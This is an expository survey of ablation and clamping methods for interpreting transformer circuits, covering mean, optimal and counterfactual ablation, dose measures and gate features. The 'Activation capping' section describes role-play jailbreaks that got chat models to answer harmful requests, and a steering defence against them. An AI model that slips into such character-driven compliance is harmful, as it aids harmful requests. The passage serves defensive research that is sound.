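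The attention weights suggest why. On normal prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they attended in the same way, but with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21), so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens and using noise only when no matching prompt exists. Results also depend on the strength of the noise. Zhang and Nanda set it at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly weaker noise a model can still recover the right answer.

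### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson explain why these methods give different results by separating two ways a replacement can reduce a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information. The inserted value may make the model respond as if it had received another prompt, or it may contradict the other activations and put later layers in a state that never occurred during training, possibly activating pathways the model does not normally use.

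Replacing a component's activation can give the model wrong information as well as remove the right information. For example, a model might have only two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, which makes the loss ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component's activation is instead replaced with its activation on the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

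Miller and colleagues observed the same thing in Pythia 2.8B, which had to name the sport of a famous athlete. There were three possible sports, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When they replaced all the activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%. When they took the activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%. This second ablation inserted knowledge about the other athlete, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that it removed more of the model's knowledge.

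Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and *partial* if it can still depend on the prompt. Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation are total. Gaussian noise is partial because the noised tokens remain partly recognisable. Counterfactual ablation is also partial, since the counterfactual prompt usually shares its template and most of its words with the original. The overlap reduces spoofing, because the borrowed activation fits its surroundings, but the model may use the leftover information to do the task.

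### The constant that does the least damage

Suppose two total ablations of the same component give different losses. Both have removed all the information about the prompt, so the extra damage from the worse one can't be due to deletion. On this basis, Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured by the best performance the model could have achieved without it. *Optimal ablation* replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss:

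a* = argmin_c E[ L( M(X | do(a = c)), M(X) ) ]

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the normal model's on the same prompt. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. They call the expected value of L the *ablation loss gap*. There is no formula for a*, so they start with the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method also used to train the model.

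To compare the methods, suppose an activation is 8 on three quarters of inputs and 12 on the rest, and the loss is the absolute difference between the replacement and the true value.

- **Zero** is off by 8 on three quarters of inputs and by 12 on the rest, so the expected loss is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12 = 9.
- **The mean** is also 9. It is off by 1 on three quarters of inputs and by 3 on the rest, which gives ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5.
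- **Resampling** draws an 8 or a 12 at random. The draw is wrong when the true value is 8 and the draw is 12, or the reverse, which has a probability of 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 3/8. Each mistake costs 4, so the expected loss is 1.5.
- **The best constant** is 8. It is right on three quarters of inputs and off by 4 on the rest, for an expected loss of 1.

The loss of 1 comes from missing information about the input. The additional 0.5 from mean ablation and from resampling, and the additional 8 from zero ablation, are spoofing by Li and Janson's definition.

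With squared error, the mean would instead be the best constant, with a loss of 3, compared with 4 for the constant 8, 6 for resampling and 84 for zero. Li and Janson note that mean ablation is optimal when the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear in the activation. The later layers of a transformer are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

The proof that no total method can beat optimal ablation is short. Let g(c) be the expected loss when the activation is held at the constant c:

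g(c) = E[ L( M(X | do(a = c)), M(X) ) ]

Any total method draws its replacement V from some distribution that does not depend on the prompt X. For zero and mean ablation, V is always the same value, and for resampling it varies. Consider only the cases where V happens to equal c. Because V is independent of X, these cases contain the same mix of prompts as before, so their expected loss is g(c). Averaging over all the values that V can take gives the loss gap of the method:

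Δ = E[ g(V) ]

By definition, g(a*) is the lowest value that g can take, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Therefore

Δ_opt = g(a*) ≤ E[ g(V) ] = Δ

The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation or noise, because in both the replacement V depends on the prompt. The prompts for which V equals c are therefore a different mix from the full set of prompts, and the loss can be lower than with any constant replacement.

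### Comparing the replacements on the IOI task

Li and Janson measured the loss gap for every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. For the counterfactual, they replaced the names in each prompt with other random names. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if a method ranks the components in the same order of importance as counterfactual ablation.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average gap |
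|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

In their original study of the circuit, Wang and colleagues used the counterfactual mean, which is the average activation over the counterfactual prompts. For the median component, spoofing as Li and Janson define it accounts for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so multiplying its results by a constant would not correct them.

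Optimal ablation, which needs no matching prompts, agrees best with counterfactual ablation. The two methods give gaps of similar size for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large for counterfactual ablation, so they must differ greatly on some components.

Li and Janson then searched for whole circuits, replacing everything outside the circuit. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the best circuit they found under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They also compared the circuits from these searches with the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with a loss 84% to 85% lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss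 only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods penalise a good circuit for spoofing outside it. Their argument assumes that the hand-found circuit contains the right parts, which is reasonable after such a detailed study, but ideally the experiment would test that assumption.

Optimal ablation can also be used in place of noise. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson studied prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and removed the subject by replacing its token vectors with a fitted constant. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise. They then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token, and the constant showed more clearly than noise which layers mattered. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group recovered more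 than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

The method can still leave some spoofing, because a component that always conveys precise information may have no value that means "unknown". The constant is also fitted to the prompts of one task, so, like the mean, it can preserve what those prompts have in common. Fitting a constant to make the damaged model work as well as possible might also bring in mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since a model with many idle mechanisms would be wasting capacity. The best constants also depend on which other parts are ablated, so the researcher would have to fit them again for every candidate circuit. This makes the method impractical for searches that remove one edge at a time.

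### When zero and mean ablation disagree

Sometimes it makes little difference whether activity is replaced with zeros or with its mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, while performance on general tasks fell by 1.0% with either.

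In other cases, the two methods point to different heads. A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B looked for the head that drives a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 12, which is active when a word appears for the second time. The table shows how much the feature's activation changed when four of the heads in that layer were ablated one at a time:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
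| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 clearly has the largest effect under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, an increase. This is only one feature in one layer, but it shows that a convincing claim about a single head can depend on the choice of replacement. The zero-ablation result for head 3 may not be an error, though. The means came from prompts that all contained a repeated word, so if head 3 signals repetition, its average output would include that signal, which mean ablation would preserve and zero ablation would delete. Using an average over ordinary text would help distinguish this explanation from spoofing.

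Mean ablation can also change the model's behavior too little to be informative. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the main experiments used zero ablation. The paper therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model does worse when the heads are completely removed, not as an accurate measure of what they contribute on normal inputs.

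Different replacement methods can give extremely different results when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits that complete the documentation of a Python function. The circuits worked when the excluded edges carried activations from a counterfactual prompt. When those edges carried mean activations, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The circuits that still worked when the method changed generally kept most of the model's edges. This fits the idea that each replaced edge adds a little spoofing, so a small circuit has to work despite a lot of it.

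### How the method changes a circuit's score

In a test of sufficiency, researchers call a circuit *faithful* if it closely reproduces the full model's behaviour. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is a score of this kind. Miller and colleagues studied how much such scores depend on the experiment. They identify six choices that define an ablation:

- **Granularity:** whether the units are attention heads and MLP blocks, or something finer such as neurons or features.
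- **Component type:** whether to replace a unit's whole output, a single edge, or an entire path from input to output.
- **Value:** what to put in place of the activation.
- **Token positions:** whether to ablate at every position or only at certain ones.
- **Direction:** whether to run the original prompt and destroy information, or to run a counterfactual prompt and restore it.
- **Set:** whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

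Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven published studies, found that no two had made the same choices, and then rescored the IOI circuit with different ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with means, leaving the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Replacing edges instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. When edges were replaced and token positions were treated separately, which best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Replacing activations with counterfactual ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs. Ablating the excluded components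 at every position also lowered the scores.

Replacing edges can lower a score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models. Keeping all the outgoing edges of every unit in the circuit, rather than only those the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit could therefore look accurate because of edges that were not supposed to be part of it.

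The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed the percentage. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave much higher scores. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 1, the averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. But the separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

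The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Sentences that named the two people in one order scored consistently higher than sentences that named them in the other order, and the score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means. The average can therefore be near 100% even if the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

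The Docstring circuit's score also depended on the ablation method. This circuit, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The researchers who discovered it had replaced the outputs of all other heads with counterfactual activations at every position. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, mean activations gave a much better score than counterfactual ones, so the discoverers' confidence in the circuit might have depended on which they used. Keeping the circuit active only at the token positions in its description lowered the score considerably, which suggests that its activity at other positions is also important.

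Some of these choices follow from how the circuit is described. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges to test a circuit described as a set of edges, and ablating at specific token positions if the description specifies them. The right replacement value depends on the research question, because the value helps determine what the circuit has to do. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation. One who wants to know how the model picks the right name, given that it will output a name, should use mean ablation.

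They demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a short program instead of training, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation deletes the positions and breaks the model, so it puts the edge in the circuit, whereas counterfactual ablation replaces them with identical positions and changes nothing, so it leaves the edge out. Other researchers had earlier tested three automatic search methods that relied on counterfactual activations, but they used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the counterfactual circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

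## How do clamping and saturating an activation differ from deleting it?

Clamping an activation means holding it at a chosen value, or within a chosen range, whatever the input. By this definition, zero and mean ablation are also clamps, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines mean ablation in these terms. Whether a clamp deletes a signal or forces it on depends on the chosen value and how later layers respond to it.

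### Constants, ranges, extremes and scaling

Suppose an activation a is 1, 4 and 9 on three prompts, and that 9 is the highest value it ever reaches. A researcher could change it in four ways:

| Operation | New value | Result on the three prompts | What still varies with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at a constant | a′ = 4 | 4, 4, 4 | nothing |
| Limit to a range | a′ = min(max(a, 2), 6) | 2, 4, 6 | values between 2 and 6 |
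| Saturate | a′ = 9 or more | 9, 9, 9 | nothing |
| Scale | a′ = 0.5 × a | 0.5, 2, 4.5 | everything, half as strongly |

Saturating an activation is a special case of clamping it, which means holding it at a constant. In both cases, the activation no longer carries information about which of the three prompts the model read. But later layers still receive the constant on every prompt, and a constant of 9 contributes more than twice as much to their input as a constant of 4.

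A model can depend heavily on a constant activation, even though it carries no information about the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) studied a few activations in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and hardly change from one text to another. When the researchers set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose to 5,729 in one model and to infinity in another. When they used the activations' average values instead, perplexity was 4.88 and 5.47. Average accuracy on a set of standard tasks was about 37% in both models with zeros, and 72% and 69% with averages. Both edits removed all variation between prompts, so the damage from the zeros must have come from losing the constant value. The paper compares these activations to bias terms, the fixed numbers that many networks add at each layer.

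Unlike the other operations, scaling keeps all the variation in an activation, unless the factor is zero. Researchers sometimes use it to simplify a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a bracket-counting circuit in which attention layers 2 and 3 write to the same coordinate of the residual stream. The researchers suspected that layer 3 only amplified layer 2's output, so they ablated layer 3 and rescaled layer 2's contribution to compensate. They warn that rescaling is a powerful edit and that using it freely can hide superposition, in which a model uses the same units to represent several unrelated things.

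### A gate that closes when it is pinned high

The choice of constant matters most when a unit inhibits something. Imagine a small circuit that answers yes-or-no questions. A gate with activation g weakens the path to "Yes" and drives the path to "No":

```
            ┌── inhibits ──> "Yes" path = max(0, 3 − g)
gate g ─────┤
            └── excites ───> "No" path  = max(0, g − 1)
```

The gate is 0 on questions whose answer is yes and 4 on questions whose answer is no. The table gives the strength of the two paths under different clamps:

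| Gate | "Yes" and "No" paths when the answer is yes | "Yes" and "No" paths when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| Held at 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Held at its mean, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Pinned at 4 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |

Clamping the gate to zero, to a high value, or to its mean removes the same information, because the gate no longer distinguishes the two kinds of question. But the clamps affect the rest of the circuit differently. Zeroing the gate opens the "Yes" path on every question, pinning it high closes that path and opens the "No" path, and setting it to its mean favors neither.

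The result also depends on which questions the researcher tests. If a researcher zeroes the gate and tests only questions whose answer is yes, nothing changes, because the gate was already at zero. The researcher might conclude that the gate is irrelevant, even though pinning it at 4 on the same questions would reverse every answer.

### Attention heads and the first token

Transformers contain gates of this kind. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can see must sum to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. Many heads then put most of the weight on the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes the common view that this is roughly a resting state, and cites a measurement that almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) goes to the first token.

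An attention head at rest, attending mostly to the first token, still adds whatever it copies from that token to the residual stream. If that vector is close to zero, the head is effectively off. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified neurons that control this by removing a neuron's contribution from a single head's input and comparing the head's behaviour with and without it. For some neurons, higher activation made the head attend more to the first token and shrank its output. Zeroing such a neuron therefore increases the head's output, while driving the neuron to its maximum reduces it.

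Researchers can silence an attention head by forcing it into its resting state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) does this by making a head put all its attention on the first token at every position, which saturates one attention weight at 1, its highest possible value. The paper tests this on three induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and measures the effect on neurons that regulate how confident the model's predictions are. Silencing one of the three heads significantly lowered the activation of one such neuron in layer 11. Silencing either of the others alone made little difference, but silencing them along with the first lowered the activation further. For comparison, the paper uses six heads that also rest on the first token most of the time but are not induction heads.

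Forcing a head's attention onto the first token can put the head in a resting state. Later layers often receive a resting head's output in normal use, which is an advantage over zeroing the output. But the method depends on the head having such a state. If the head copies something substantial from the first token, the method inserts that content at every position.

### Gate features in Gemma 3

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a larger circuit with an inhibitory gate and shows why readers need to know what a paper means by "ablating". The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In the main setting, they added the vector at layer 37. The model reported an injection in a minority of the trials that had one, and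 never in trials without one.

To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of an MLP block as a sum of readable features. They picked the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. The gates are typically most active when there is no injection. A strong injection suppresses them, even if the researchers reverse the added vector. Many of them are also active in ordinary text just before a negative answer, as in "can't say no".

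The interventions all followed one formula. The researchers added this vector to the output of the MLP block at the last token of the prompt:

Δ = (T − F) × d

where F is the feature's current activation, T is the activation they want it to have and d is the direction in which the feature writes. To "ablate" a feature during an injection, they set T to the feature's value on the same prompt without an injection. For a gate, that value is high. Ablating the gates in this experiment therefore meant turning them back on, not setting them to zero.

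Restoring the gates to their normal values reduced the share of trials in which the model reported an injection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the opposite test, the researchers copied the low gate values from runs with an injection into runs without one, and the model then falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Both results match the small circuit above, in which high gates keep the answer at "No" and lowering them lets some "Yes" answers through.

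The paper presents the first result as evidence that the gates are causally necessary for detection. More precisely, detection requires the gates to become quiet. A reader who assumed that "ablated" meant "zeroed" would wrongly conclude that active gates help the model detect an injection, when they hinder it.

The model still had some information about the injected concept after ablation. In a separate test, the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, and asked it to name the concept. Ablating the gates lowered its success rate from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller fall. Ablating the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect, so "Yes" seems to depend on suppressing the "No" response rather than on any small set of features that promotes "Yes".

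Other features, which the paper calls evidence carriers, suppress the gates. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and most are in the layers just after the injection. The same formula has the opposite effect on these features. It turns them down, because they are weak without an injection. When the researchers ablated the carriers of the strongest gate, the gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six example concepts, which confirms that the carriers inhibit it. However, ablating the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group appears to be essential.

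### Measuring a clamp as a dose

In the gate example, we could see which constant was neutral because we knew the circuit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a way to work it out from recorded activations. They take a prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′, and measure the activation of one unit on both:

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

The midpoint m is what the two prompts share, and the contrast Δ is how they differ. If a researcher clamps the unit to a value v, the dose is

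λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its normal value for this prompt. A dose of −1 gives it the value from the counterfactual prompt, a change that Ahmad and colleagues call full inversion. A dose of 0 sets it exactly halfway between the two values.

Suppose a unit is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. For the true statement, m = 4 and Δ = 2 − 6 = −4. Clamping the unit to 5 gives a dose of 2(4 − 5)/(−4) = +0.5. For the false statement, the contrast has the opposite sign, so every dose does too:

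| Clamp to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3 | −3 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Clamping this unit to 4, the midpoint between its activations on the true and false statements, removes its signal about truth. Clamping it to 0 more than reverses the signal on the true statement, because 0 is further in the "false" direction than the unit's normal activation on the false statement. On the false statement, the same clamp exaggerates the normal signal. Zero would be neutral only if the midpoint were zero, which Ahmad and colleagues say is rare for units specialised for a task.

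Mean ablation is neutral on average if the researcher computes the mean from equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from neutral for a single pair. Suppose the overall mean is 4 and the unit's activations on the two statements in a pair are 6 and 5. The midpoint of that pair is 5.5 and the contrast is −1, so the dose is 2(5.5 − 4)/(−1) = −3. Pairs with small contrasts get large doses, and in the experiments the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1.

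Resampling gives a dose close to +1, and changes almost nothing, if the replacement comes from a prompt of the same class, but a dose close to −1 if it comes from the opposite class. The average dose can be 0 even though hardly any single run is near 0, which helps explain why a single resampled activation gives such a noisy measurement.

Ahmad and colleagues applied these doses to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether statements were true or false, and the statements in each pair differed only in one fact. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They clamped these core neurons at doses from +1 down to −7. The table shows how much each step lowered the margin between "True" and "False" on true statements in three of the models:

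| Model | +1 to −1 | −1 to −3 | −3 to −5 | −5 to −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.07 | 2.27 | 2.48 | 2.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.85 | 2.38 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.26 | 5.07 | 3.56 | 2.17 |

At full inversion, the average margin in all three models still favoured the right answer. It changed sign somewhere between −1 and −3. A zero clamp that happened to fall at −3 could therefore reverse the model's answer, even though swapping in the activation from an actual false statement would not. The clamp would then make the neurons seem to affect the answer more than they do on natural inputs.

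Past full inversion, each further step has less effect in Gemma and Qwen, but not in Llama. Ahmad and colleagues saw the same flattening in individual units that read from the core neurons. Of 81 such units, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and their responses were nearly linear between +1 and −1. Most of them oppose the core neurons, which matters for explaining self-repair. Past full inversion, only 10 of the 68 continued along the same line. A researcher therefore can't estimate the effect of a moderate clamp by scaling down the effect of an extreme one.

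Calculating the dose requires a matched pair of prompts and a single number to clamp. With more than two classes, the same clamp can be a different dose for each later unit that takes the clamped activation as input. The experiments covered only one task, with a single-token answer. Even so, anyone who has recorded a unit's activations on matched prompts can calculate the dose before running an ablation.

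### Editing only part of a unit's range

A constant clamp overwrites a unit on every prompt, including prompts where the unit serves a different function. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) by editing a unit only when its activation falls in a certain range. Their units are single coordinates of a layer's output, not neurons inside an MLP block.

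Different concepts share many of their most active coordinates. Haider and colleagues compared the 30% of GPT-2 coordinates with the highest activations for positive film reviews with the top 30% for negative reviews, and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. But a coordinate's activations often clustered around different values for different concepts. For one coordinate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, news stories near the middle of the technology cluster were about computer chips. Stories near the top mixed technology with business, and those near the bottom mixed it with sport or world news.

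For each concept, one method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the coordinate's activations and edits only those between μ − τσ and μ + τσ, where τ sets the width of the range. If μ = 3, σ = 0.5 and τ = 2, the range is 2 to 4, so the method edits an activation of 2.7 but leaves an activation of 5 unchanged. Compared with masking whole coordinates, this reduced unwanted damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 points in the Llama model. Performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed the same or improved in most settings, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly.

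The method can only separate concepts whose activations are already separate. Haider and colleagues found limited overlap in the most active coordinates, but much more in the less active ones and in the early layers of GPT-2. Where the activations of two concepts overlap, an edit aimed at one also affects the other.

### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) limit an activation to a range in the more usual sense. They leave it alone while it is inside the range and move it to the edge when it goes outside. They wanted to stop chat models from slipping out of their role as helpful assistants. Users can cause this on purpose by telling the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. It can also happen gradually, especially in long conversations about a user's emotional problems or about whether the model is conscious.

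To find a direction for this role, Lu and colleagues had models answer 240 questions both as themselves and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They averaged the activations for each character. At every layer, they subtracted the average over all the fully played characters from the average for the model's normal responses. The difference is the Assistant Axis, and activations further along it are more typical of the normal assistant.

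Capping changes the residual stream vector h with this rule:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h lies along it, and τ is the threshold. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure ⟨h, v⟩ and subtract τ.
2. If the result is zero or positive, the minimum is 0 and h does not change.
3. If the result is negative, add just enough of v to bring h up to the threshold.

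For example, if v = (1, 0) and τ = 10, the rule changes h = (7, 2) to (10, 2) but leaves h = (14, 2) unchanged. It changes only the component along v. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum on how assistant-like the activation can be.

Lu and colleagues chose the threshold from 912,000 recorded responses, both normal and role-playing. Of the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They describe the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, so they seem to count percentiles down from the assistant end. They also report that the 25th percentile is close to the average for normal assistant responses. If so, the floor is near the middle of normal behaviour, and capping must slightly change many ordinary responses as well as the unusual ones.

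Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71). The researchers applied the cap at every token.

They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with instructions to play a character suited to it. Without capping, the models gave harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, as judged by another language model. Capping reduced this rate by nearly 60%. They also tested the models' abilities with IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They found no overall loss of ability, and some capping settings slightly improved some scores.

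Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked the best ones using these tests, so the trade-off may be less favourable on new prompts. They also compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four tests of ability, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

The exact direction seems to matter. Capping along the main direction in which the characters differ reduced harmful responses less than capping along the Assistant Axis, although the two directions are similar. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, the model refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, but it still took on the role, so capping had evidently not removed its ability to play a character.

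### When is a clamp a form of steering?

Steering means changing activations to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, usually by adding the same vector at every token. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work on the Assistant Axis, describes capping as a "light-touch" alternative to constant steering. It says constant steering could also reduce harmful responses but risks hurting the model's capabilities. In the example above, constant steering that adds 3 along the axis would move 7 to 10 and 14 to 17, whereas capping changes only the 7.

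Capping is still steering, because it pushes low activations towards the assistant end of the axis and leaves the variation above the floor intact. The experiment therefore shows that low values on the axis contribute to harmful responses, but not what the model would do if the axis carried no information. To test that, a researcher would have to set every activation to the same value on the axis.

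A constant clamp, by contrast, can switch off a signal and steer the model at the same time. Ahmad and colleagues show that if later units respond linearly, any constant clamp removes the difference that the unit makes between two classes of prompt. The clamp can also shift the response to both classes by the same amount, but it can't reverse the difference, which would require a different value for each class. In the example with activations of 6 and 2, clamping to 4, 0 or 10 makes the unit useless for telling true statements from false ones. Clamping to 0 also pushes both statements towards "false", and clamping to 10 pushes both towards "true".

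To check whether a clamp only removes a signal or also steers the model, researchers can apply the same clamp to both true and false statements. If the model becomes less certain on both, the clamp has mostly switched the signal off. If the answers to both move in the same direction, the clamp is also steering. Testing only one class can't separate these cases, because a push towards "false" on true statements looks just like a loss of information. The same problem arises when researchers clamp features to negative values to remove knowledge from a model.

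Li and Janson observed that some components always convey something precise. Units like these have no neutral value, so "off" only has meaning relative to a baseline. The experiment on Gemma's gates used runs without an injection as its baseline. Resetting the gates to that baseline removed their response to the injection, even though it turned the gates themselves on.

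## At which level of the network should the cut be made?

Whatever value replaces the activations, the researcher has to decide how much of the network to ablate. Ablating a large part probably removes the suspected circuit, along with everything else that runs through that part. A smaller cut does less unrelated damage but can miss a mechanism spread over many units.

| Level | What the cut overwrites | What else passes through the same place |
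|---|---|---|
| Layer | the output of all its heads and its MLP block | every other function of those components |
| Attention head | one vector at each token position | the head's other signals, to every later component |
| Connection | one component's term in the sum that one later component reads | other signals between the same two components |
| Attention between two tokens | the weight that heads at one token give to another token | everything those heads would copy from that token |
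| Neuron | one number | other features that activate the same neuron |
| Direction | the part of a vector that lies along one line | features whose directions overlap with that line |
| Feature | one term in a sparse autoencoder's sum | anything unrelated that the autoencoder put into the same term |

### Layers and heads

To remove a layer, researchers usually set its output to zero. The residual stream then passes through unchanged, so later layers still receive everything earlier layers added to it. Overwriting the residual stream at a given position is more drastic because it also deletes what all the earlier layers added there.

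Models can often lose many layers and still perform a task. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied Mamba, a language model that has a residual stream but is not a transformer. They repeatedly removed the layer whose removal least reduced accuracy on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and found that they could remove about half of the layers with little effect. GPT-2 small was similarly robust. Mamba's answers did, however, depend heavily on layers 0 and 39. Researchers can use results like this to narrow their search to particular layers, but one layer of GPT-2 small still contains 12 heads and 3,072 neurons.

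A single head can also carry more than one signal. Wang and colleagues found two in the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. One signal identifies the name, and the other identifies the position where it first occurred. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong person. The result roughly followed a simple sum:

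logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T works the same way for the name signal, but is 0 if the signal comes from an unrelated name. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30 (measured 3.55). Reversing only the position signal gives −1.32 (measured −0.99), so the model favours the wrong name. Ablating the heads would remove both signals at once, so it could not show that position matters more.

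### Cutting one connection

Miller and colleagues warn that replacing a head's output can have unintended side effects, because it changes the input of every later component. Cutting a connection changes the input of only one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso write the operation as a subtraction and an addition:

new input to j = input to j − output of i + replacement for i

Suppose component i writes 5 and all the other early components together write 2, so every later component reads 7. If a researcher cuts the connection from i to j by replacing the 5 with zero in j's input, j reads 2 and the other later components still read 7. Cutting all of i's outgoing connections would be the same as ablating i.

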